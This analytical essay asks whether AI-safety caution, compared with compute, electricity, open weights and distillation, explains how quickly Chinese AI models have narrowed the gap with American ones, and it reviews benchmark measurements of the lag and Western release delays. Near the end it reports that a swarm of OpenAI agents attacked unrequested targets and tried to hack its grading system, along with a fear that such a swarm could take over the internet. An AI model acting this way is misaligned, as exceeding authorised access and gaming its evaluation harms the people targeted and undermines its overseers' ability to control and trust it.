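# Does concern about AI safety explain the pace of China's AI development? Caution, chips, electricity, open weights and state planning compared

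## The claim that safety fears helped China, and the other explanations

Chinese developers of artificial intelligence (AI) once trailed their American competitors by as much as five years, but by July 2026 the gap had shrunk to a few months, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). People who follow the industry disagree about the cause. Some American officials and executives blame fear of AI in the United States, which they say holds American companies back or turns governments against them. Others point to China's electricity, state planning, practice of giving models away, or what its engineers learned from American work while short of chips.

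The disagreement sharpened after July 16, 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones on several tests and cost less to use. The next day David Sacks wrote on X that the United States was "tying itself in knots". Sacks, a technology investor, was President Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March, according to the newsletter The Algorithm, and still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that he was referring to bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. He told Axios that the danger was "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning companies that try to bend rules to their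 own advantage.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, rejected the diagnosis. In *An open letter to David Sacks* later that month, he agreed that China was closing the gap, but not because America regulated AI too much. *China has all but caught up* urged Congress to investigate how the United States had squandered its lead. Marcus asked whether the country had bet everything on a single technology that others could replicate, and whether companies had guarded their secrets badly. He also asked about Chinese subsidies and espionage, and about American immigration rules, noting that Kimi's founder had studied at Carnegie Mellon and then gone home. He did not list regulation as a possible cause, but he was raising questions for an inquiry that nobody had held, so they do not refute Sacks.

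### What Huang and Sacks have said, and what they stand to gain

Sacks had been making the case all year. At Davos in January he called the "doomer" outlook a "self-inflicted injury". Critics use "doomer" for people who think AI may cause catastrophe. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reported his worry about a "fit of pessimism" and 1,200 different state laws. Sacks also cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI was more beneficial than harmful. On June 8 he warned against "an FDA for AI", a regulator that would license models as the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". He conceded in the same interview that Mythos, a model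 from the American company Anthropic, was "at the level of a cyber weapon".

The other prominent voice is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. "Doomer messages causes policy," he said on a podcast in January 2026, though he added that doomers also say "a lot of very sensible things" (Landymore, *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*). In March he went further, saying he had been surprised by "how deep the doomers were integrated" in Washington (Stratechery, *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, 2026). He warned that if fear kept AI from spreading through American industry, the country would repeat the fate of Europe, which invented much of the last industrial revolution only for America to exploit it. In July he told Axios that talk of human extinction was "complete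 nonsense" (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*). In August he allowed that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but some weeks later he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) notes that his position had hardened.

None of these remarks includes an estimate of time lost, and Huang has given more than one explanation. In November 2025, he said China was "going to win the AI race" and complained about both Western "cynicism" and rules that kept Nvidia out of China, according to TechRadar's *China is going to win the AI race*. A month later, he talked about electricity and the speed of construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Huang Says U.S. Risks Trailing China in AI Without Energy Reforms* (2025). In the week after Kimi K3's release, he saw "zero possibility" of China running American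 companies off the road, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026).

Huang wants to sell chips to China. *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (The Straits Times, 2026) judges that no American argued harder for those sales, with billions of dollars at stake. His position became much more awkward late in 2026, when Congress questioned him about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Huang denied that Megaspeed had diverted chips and said that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Under questioning, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*), after saying for years that he was certain they had not (CBS News, 2026,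 *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*).

Sacks invests in AI, and he had spent more than a year shaping the policy whose results were now in question. Marcus has proposed an international AI laboratory since 2016, modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, and a race that nobody can win would be a good argument for building one. The companies that warn most loudly about AI also have a stake. Five weeks before Kimi K3, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block models that fail independent safety tests, and critics say such rules would entrench the leading firms. Because all these speakers have interests in the debate, it is worth looking for evidence that does not depend on them.

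### Models, compute and the three layers of competition

The AI models discussed here are very long lists of numbers called weights or parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *What will the White House do about China’s new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026). During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, code and images through the model, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. To run the trained model, a computer uses the fixed weights to work out a reply to each request.

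Training a model and running it both need compute, meaning processing power, and most of it comes from specialised chips. *But China?* (O'Byrne, 2026) explains that Nvidia designed its chips to draw video games, which takes thousands of small calculations at once, and that training a model turned out to need the same kind of arithmetic. Running a popular model also takes a lot of compute. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, therefore affect both training and running models.

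A developer can keep its model's weights private and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model. Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3 this way, as an open-weight model. Competitors can still copy some of a private model's ability through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training their own models on them.

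Huang divides the industry into five layers, which Nvidia lists from the bottom up as energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Three are enough for comparing countries: compute (including the electricity and buildings it needs), models, and applications, such as the use of models in factories, hospitals and armies. A country can lead in one and trail in another. Cheap models may also help the other layers. Gavin Baker, an investor, called Kimi K3 bad news for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for "every other AI layer" (The Next Web, *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”*).

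Huang and Sacks were also talking about different layers. Sacks was reacting to a model and its test scores, while Huang's warning in March was about applications, specifically Americans being too frightened to use AI. Kimi K3's scores are therefore not evidence for Huang's warning, and adoption figures would do little to support Sacks's claim.

### Three versions of the claim

AI-safety concern is the worry that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, through misuse or because people lose control of it. It doesn't include worries about bias, jobs or copyright, a distinction that matters here because the people who blame fear tend not to make it. When Sacks wrote, the weekend after Kimi K3, that "woke lobotomized models" were the enemy of American competitiveness, his complaint was partly political. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, replied that the administration's own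 "freak out", which Sacks had defended, had forced the over-strict filters. CMSWire's *Everything you need to know about Kimi K3* records the exchange.

One version of the claim is that safety concern slowed Western developers. Huang had something like this in mind when he objected to the limits on who could use Mythos: "Holding Anthropic back is not in the benefit of the United States." Testing this claim would require knowing when a company had a model ready, when it released the model, and whether anything besides safety, such as a shortage of chips to serve customers, explained the delay.

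Another version of the claim is that Chinese developers went faster because they did not share the concern about safety. TechRadar's *'I don’t like it when doomers are out scaring people'* predicts that China will "pay even less attention to safety and guardrails". Supporting this version requires showing both that Chinese firms do less safety work and that the work they skip would have slowed them down. Chinese firms also have burdens of their own. *What the interrogation of Jensen Huang is really all about* (2026) describes a Chinese effort aimed largely at information that the Communist Party considers harmful, while American developers have concentrated on stopping AI from going rogue.

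Another version of the claim, the one Huang gave on the podcast, is about policy. It requires both that safety fears led to a policy and that the policy gave China an advantage. *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (Swanson, 2026) offers several candidates. One is New York's moratorium on data centres, but its connection to safety fears looks weak, since the objections Swanson sets out to answer are about electricity bills, water and where to build. The connection is much stronger for the export controls that the White House put on Fable, a leading Anthropic model, in June 2026, after Anthropic had warned that the related Mythos was a dangerous cyber-weapon. In that case safety concern did lead the government to restrict an American developer, though this leaves open whether the restriction helped China.

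Much of what Sacks said in 2026, though, is a forecast, which may prove right but doesn't explain the progress China had already made. He was describing a possible future when he said "If we have 1,200 different AI laws." Federal pre-approval of models was still only a proposal in July, so it could hardly have delayed the American models that Kimi K3 was measured against.

### The rival explanations

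China has plenty of electricity for data centres, while American companies wait for power. Its government plans to lead the world in AI by the end of the decade and puts money and resources behind that plan. Chinese firms also publish their weights, which the technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW lets them "enlist the global AI community in improving and testing their models". Graylin also thinks the shortage of chips forced them to be more creative and efficient. Other accounts say they got round the shortage by renting computers abroad and buying smuggled chips, or that they copied. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology to build Kimi. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, played that down and credited talent, infrastructure and resources. The investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Sacks about regulation but added that American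 immigration policy was scaring talent away.

Most of these can be true together, and several lean on each other. Electricity is of little use without chips to power.

### What would the gap have been otherwise?

If something caused China to catch up, China would be further behind without it. The test for each proposed cause is therefore how long the lag would have been without it, had everything else stayed the same. The lag is the number of months between an American model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it.

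Suppose an American company releases a model in January and a Chinese company matches it in May, a lag of four months. If the American model was ready in December and safety testing delayed its release by a month, the lag without testing would have been five months, so safety concern explains one month of the narrowing. But if the Chinese company also learned from the American model once it was public, an earlier release might have let it finish half a month sooner. The lag without testing would then have been four and a half months, and safety concern would explain only half a month of the narrowing. Chinese developers therefore gain less from American delays when they depend more on American releases.

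Progress depends on whichever input is in shortest supply, so removing some other obstacle changes little. In the same March interview in which Huang complained about doomers, Stratechery asked him what was limiting the industry. "I think it's probably close on everything," he said. "You couldn't double anything, really." He most wanted land, power and buildings to become available faster. If he was right, a ban on data centres could seriously slow progress, but dropping a month of safety tests would not have increased the supply of chips.

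The lag also depends on how fast American developers move, so it is not a direct measure of China's speed. After the release of Kimi K3, Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI research, put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. The gap could have narrowed because Chinese developers sped up or because American developers slowed down. Cheap electricity, state money and more efficient methods affect China's own speed. Distillation does too, but only while there is a stronger model to copy, so it helps more with catching up than with getting ahead. An American company that holds back a finished model for a month narrows the gap without speeding China up, and may even slow China down if Chinese engineers were waiting to learn from the release.

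## How far Chinese models trail American ones, and how the gap is measured

Estimates of the lag in 2026 ran from a couple of weeks to nine months. The low figure appears in the headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, on the launch of Kimi K3 in July. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on Chinese developers. The estimates differ partly because American companies pulled ahead again in the autumn, and partly because people used different tests and definitions of a lag.

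### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. No single benchmark can track the gap for long, because models tend to get nearly everything right within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Students who sit different exams can be compared if the exams share a few questions, because the shared questions show which exam was harder. For the ECI, Epoch estimates each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability, choosing the values that best fit all the recorded scores.

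Every model to lead this index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The 14-month gap was probably with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which led the index for roughly a year.

CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, uses a simpler version of the same method. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

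p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI reports ability in points, and every 200 extra points triple the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model has an even chance at a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 200 points better has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gave it 800 points. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. These scores imply that on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI put the lag at eight months because the closest American match for V4 Pro, GPT-5, had come out about that much earlier.

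DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implied a lag of only two months. DeepSeek and CAISI had chosen different tests. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, at most three percentage points below GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. It scored 46% against 79% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which are also mostly private, and 32% against 71% on a set of hacking challenges.

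CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look bad. But it is an American agency grading a Chinese competitor, so an outside check is useful. Epoch AI reached almost the same verdict, giving V4 Pro an ECI of 149.7 and GPT-5 an ECI of 150.0.

### Votes, rankings and percentages

Other yardsticks show a much smaller gap. Arena, a website, shows people two anonymous answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, people should prefer it with probability

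1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the best American model 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one. A lead of that size implies that people would prefer the American model 56% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. Anthropic's 54-point lead over Alibaba in March (1,503 to 1,449) implies a 58% preference. Stanford HAI concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

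That seems fair for requests that a visitor can judge by reading two answers. But few visitors can tell which of two long proofs is correct, so a model could be much better at difficult work and still win only slightly more than half the votes.

Several reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Such percentages are a poor guide to how many months Chinese models trail American ones, because they vary widely between tests. V4 Pro was 3% behind GPT-5.5 on one of the mathematics contests and 44% behind on PortBench.

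In late October, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, which scores models from 0 to 100. The new version included real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that are kept private. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), compared the results in early December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 62, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Kimi's score was 28% below the leader's, while China Daily had put the gap at 3% two months earlier.

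Qi, who runs an AI business in China, notes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and 12th on the new one. New American releases probably explain some of that fall. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked a different Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, first on October 28, but it had lost the top spot by December. Qi nevertheless thinks the revision was reasonable, because the new tasks are closer to the work people now want from models.

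### What the tests of Kimi K3 found

Kimi K3 is the best example of how much the measures can disagree. It entered the old Artificial Analysis index in third place, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but entered Arena's code ranking in first, according to RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026). RANE adds that these rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos, which was not publicly available. In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lag by six to eight months.

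The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked out the lag from two different indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 fell between Opus 4.8, which had come out 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, which had come out 37 days earlier. That makes the lag 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, K3 had a preliminary, unofficial score of 155.5, close to models that OpenAI had released in February and March, which makes the lag 4.4 to 5.3 months. The analyst prefers the ECI because 58% of the other index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by itself.)

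Moonshot's own selection of tests was also lopsided. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents.

K3 ranked first in a contest to build web pages, with a rating of 1,679 against Fable 5's 1,631, but it was much weaker at mathematics. It solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level questions, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

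UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found another gap in hacking. The British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking before K3. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven.

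The testers also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the victim's machine, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures raw ability, and the public versions would refuse more. They called the results preliminary, partly because K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone.

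So K3 had caught up at writing code for web pages but was far behind at advanced mathematics and hacking. Fedasiuk's claim holds for some tasks and some rankings of released models, but not for general ability as the ECI measures it.

### Why the yardsticks disagree

Because anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, they can end up in a model's training data by accident, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score improves. Private benchmarks make both much harder. *How far behind are open models?* measured the difference this makes across 17 benchmarks. It divided each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model reached each level. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag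 of 4.3 months. In 2026 open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Restricting the analysis to Chinese models barely changed the results for the period since mid-2024.

Private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can make a model perform worse. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could inflate its scores but would not explain Anthropic's. But the analysis also suggests that the gap could be even larger in everyday work than on private tests, because developers train on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain and the big American companies have more customers to learn from.

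The measured gap also depends on whether it is counted from when a company's staff get a model or from when outsiders do. Anthropic's staff had Mythos by February 24, 2026, and outsiders first got a preview on April 7. Counting from the internal date would add six weeks to the time a Chinese company takes to match Mythos. But the Chinese company will also have had its model for a while before releasing it, so this correction could add at most six weeks.

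A gap in points is also different from a gap in months. These are the ECI scores of some leading models. K3's score is scaling01's estimate, Fable 5.2's comes from Epoch's November 11 newsletter, and the others come from a table Epoch published in the summer.

| Model | Country | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | November 18, 2025 | 153.4 |
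| GPT-5.3 Codex | United States | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | April 20, 2026 | 151.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | United States | April 23, 2026 | 161.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | April 24, 2026 | 149.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | China | May 19, 2026 | 153.2 |
| Fable 5 | United States | June 9, 2026 | 161.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | June 16, 2026 | 152.7 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 16, 2026 | 155.5 |
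| Fable 5.2 | United States | November 9, 2026 | 174 |

Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days apart and differ by 1.7 points, well within the margin of error. Yet V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind the first American model at its level, GPT-5, while K2.6 was only five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. The American frontier had hardly moved between August and November 2025, so a model slightly better than GPT-5 looked three months more up to date.

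The same thing explains why two of Epoch's figures seem not to match. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed state-of-the-art closed models by four months and 8 points. They compared the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

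The lag also depends on when it is measured. It drops when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one. K3 was about five months behind at its launch in July. Without a better Chinese model, the lag would have reached nine months by early November, even if nobody in China had slowed down. But Kimi K3.1 Pro followed, so the lag on this scale was presumably somewhat shorter.

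All these figures measure the time since American models were where Chinese models are now. The time China will need to reach the current American level tends to be longer when the leaders are speeding up. K3 scores 155.5, which is 18.5 points below Fable 5.2. If Chinese models keep improving at Moonshot's recent rate of about 14 points a year, they will reach 174 around November 2027, a year after Fable 5.2. For Mythos, which scaling01 puts at 161, the same kind of projection gave 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14. The forecasters at Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach 160 by March 2027, about nine months after Fable 5.

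### Is China improving faster?

If Chinese models were improving faster than American ones, the lag would shrink and eventually reverse. If both were improving at the same speed, the lag would stay the same, and the Chinese line on a chart would be the American line moved a few months to the right.

The ECI supports the second picture. Epoch AI says the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. When scaling01 fitted a line to each country's best models up to July 2026, the lines were about six months apart and did not cross at any future date. The analyst also fitted a line for each company. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year (18 without Mythos), Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, was gaining 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot were each gaining about 14. A few releases can change these slopes a lot. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related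 Discontents* that K3's score lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

Chinese models' scores rose faster than American models' on the old Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would take the lead in late 2027. That projection seems weak now that the best Chinese model is 18 points behind on Artificial Analysis's harder tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and had grown since, on both public and private benchmarks.

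Most of the lasting reduction in China's lag, from more than a year to several months, had happened by early 2025. Since then, Chinese developers have mostly kept pace with a fast-moving frontier. A cause that began only in 2026 can therefore explain at most the fluctuations in the lag since that point.

### Converting compute into months

Export controls, electricity and state money all act at least partly through compute, so comparing them requires a way to turn a difference in compute into months. Suppose the compute used to train the leading American models grows by a factor g every year, and American developers have R times as much of it as Chinese ones. Chinese developers then have as much as the Americans had t years ago, where g^t = R. Solving for t and multiplying by 12 gives

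lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

If R is 10, a round figure for the American compute advantage that depends on how one counts chips, and g is 4.5, the lag should be ln 10 / ln 4.5 = 2.30 / 1.50 ≈ 1.5 years, or about 18 months. Doubling China's compute would cut R to 5 and the lag to about 13 months.

Training compute may be growing more slowly than 4.5-fold a year. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 in early 2023 took 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations and that training Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 3.5 × 10^26 by February 2025, which is growth of 4.3-fold a year. Using Grok 4 from July 2025 as the endpoint lowers the rate to 3.9-fold, though Epoch calls its estimate for that model speculative. The predicted lag would then be 19 or 20 months, so it doesn't depend much on which of these rates is correct. Epoch's summer table has no such estimates for GPT-5.5 or Fable 5, and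 growth may have changed since 2025.

The formula assumes that compute alone determines how good a model is and that both countries' compute grows at the same steady rate. The first assumption is clearly too strong, since Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, by Epoch's rough estimates, and scored about three points lower. The formula also treats R as the ratio between individual training runs. That can differ from the ratio between the countries' total chips, because chips also serve customers and run experiments, and a company with few chips can put a larger share of them into one big run. The result is best read as the lag a compute disadvantage would cause if nothing made up for it.

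Something evidently offsets China's disadvantage in computing power. The measured lag averages seven months, which would correspond to an American compute advantage of only 2.4 times if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. The mismatch between compute and performance is even larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch estimates that its training took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, less than half of what GPT-4 had needed three years earlier. Based on compute alone, V4 Pro should have scored lower on the ECI than GPT-4, which scores about 126, but it scored 149.7.

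Better methods are part of the answer. Moonshot said that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, meaning that the same compute produced about 2.5 times as much improvement. But American developers also find better methods, so they shorten the lag only if Chinese developers find more of them or can use what the Americans find.

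If every new method reached both countries at once and efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year (Moonshot's figure, used only as an illustration), the leaders' effective compute would grow by 4.5 × 2.5, or about 11-fold a year. A tenfold disadvantage would then amount to a lag of 11 months instead of 18. That leaves about four months to explain if the true lag is seven months, and between one and three if it is eight to ten, as the private benchmarks indicate. Distillation, chips rented abroad or smuggled in, better engineering, and an American advantage in training compute smaller than tenfold could each explain part of the difference.

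## Western developers that delay or withhold models on safety grounds

Caution among American developers could explain some of the months that chips and methods do not. The lag is measured from the day an American model is released, so delaying a release makes Chinese developers appear closer behind.

Whether they really are closer depends on what work the caution interrupts. When a company spends six weeks testing a finished model, or offers it only to a few trusted customers, its researchers can keep working on the next one and use the finished model to help. The company loses sales and whatever it would have learned from ordinary users, but its research need not slow down. Moving engineers or chips from building models to making them safe does slow research, at least if those engineers or chips were in short supply. Postponing a training run, alone or by agreement with competitors, delays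 that model and probably the ones after it.

### Early delays, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English. It published a small version but held back the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Holding back the weights kept OpenAI ahead for only six months, because it had described its method in a paper. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and Nvidia announced a similar model more than five times as large.

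In January 2020, Google researchers described a chatbot called Meena. Managers turned down requests to let the public try it, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Google also kept Meena's successor, LaMDA, mostly in-house. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, more than three years after describing Meena. This is the clearest case of a cautious company losing its lead, but Google lost it to OpenAI, an American start-up. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its Ernie Bot five days before Bard opened. Google's managers were also worried mainly about false or offensive answers and the company's reputation, rather than catastrophe.

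Anthropic's first delay was motivated more directly by concern about AI safety. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up the AI race. Claude went on sale in March 2023, almost a year later. OpenAI again gained the most, because it released ChatGPT in the meantime.

OpenAI then waited about seven months to release GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. In that time, its staff and more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Some of this work also made GPT-4 more accurate and useful, so safety doesn't explain the whole delay. Chinese developers probably took 14 months from the release to match GPT-4. If OpenAI had released it as soon as training ended,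 and the earlier release hadn't helped Chinese developers match it sooner, the lag would have been 21 months. Caution may therefore have shortened the 2023 lag by up to seven months, but the lag was still the longest on record.

Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no laboratory announced a pause. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July, and Anthropic released Claude 2 the same month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and did not claim to be following it. Since no laboratory observed the pause, it can't have helped China.

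Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down "made little sense back then". He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act by themselves, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones.

### Mythos and the June ban

The main case of 2026 is Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to selected outsiders because of its hacking ability. Ordinary customers had to wait for Fable 5, which has about the same ECI score (161). It came out on June 9, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos in late February.

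Customers could get a model of that standard much sooner from OpenAI, which released GPT-5.5 Pro, with a score of 161.3, on April 23. Anthropic's caution therefore delayed public access to that level of ability by about eight weeks at most, and probably by less, because any company needs some time between finishing a model and selling it. No Chinese developer reached that level in those weeks, and Kimi K3 was still more than five points short of it in July.

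One company's delay slows the American frontier only until another American company catches up. China gains the full length of the delay only if the other leading American companies are at least that far behind or also slow down.

In June the White House also imposed a delay on Anthropic, banning Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and had presumably done most of the training by June, so the ban can hardly have given Moonshot time to catch up.

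### The call to pace the frontier

Until the summer of 2026, each company had mostly decided for itself how careful to be. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the US government to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. By mid-September, nearly 1,400 had signed. Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that such tools would let companies prove they were keeping their promises, but that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

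Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in his first essay on pacing, published on September 12. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack into the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

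His idea of pacing was that companies would continue training but take enough time to align their models, which means getting them to behave as intended, and outsiders would check the results. He proposed that outside evaluators work within each company with the same access as employees, and he immediately committed Anthropic to this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

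Under this plan, Amodei wrote, "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" (quoted by Berkowitz, 2026, in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He warned that Chinese projects would overtake American companies if they slowed down by more than their lead. He already held this view in early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down was "absolutely correct". At the time, he proposed using export controls to build a lead of, for example, two years and spending six months of it on safety.

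The lead in 2026 is much shorter than that. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he said in November that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If he was right, America could not wait a year or two by itself without falling behind. It would first have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei proposed both, calling for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation as well as talks with Beijing.

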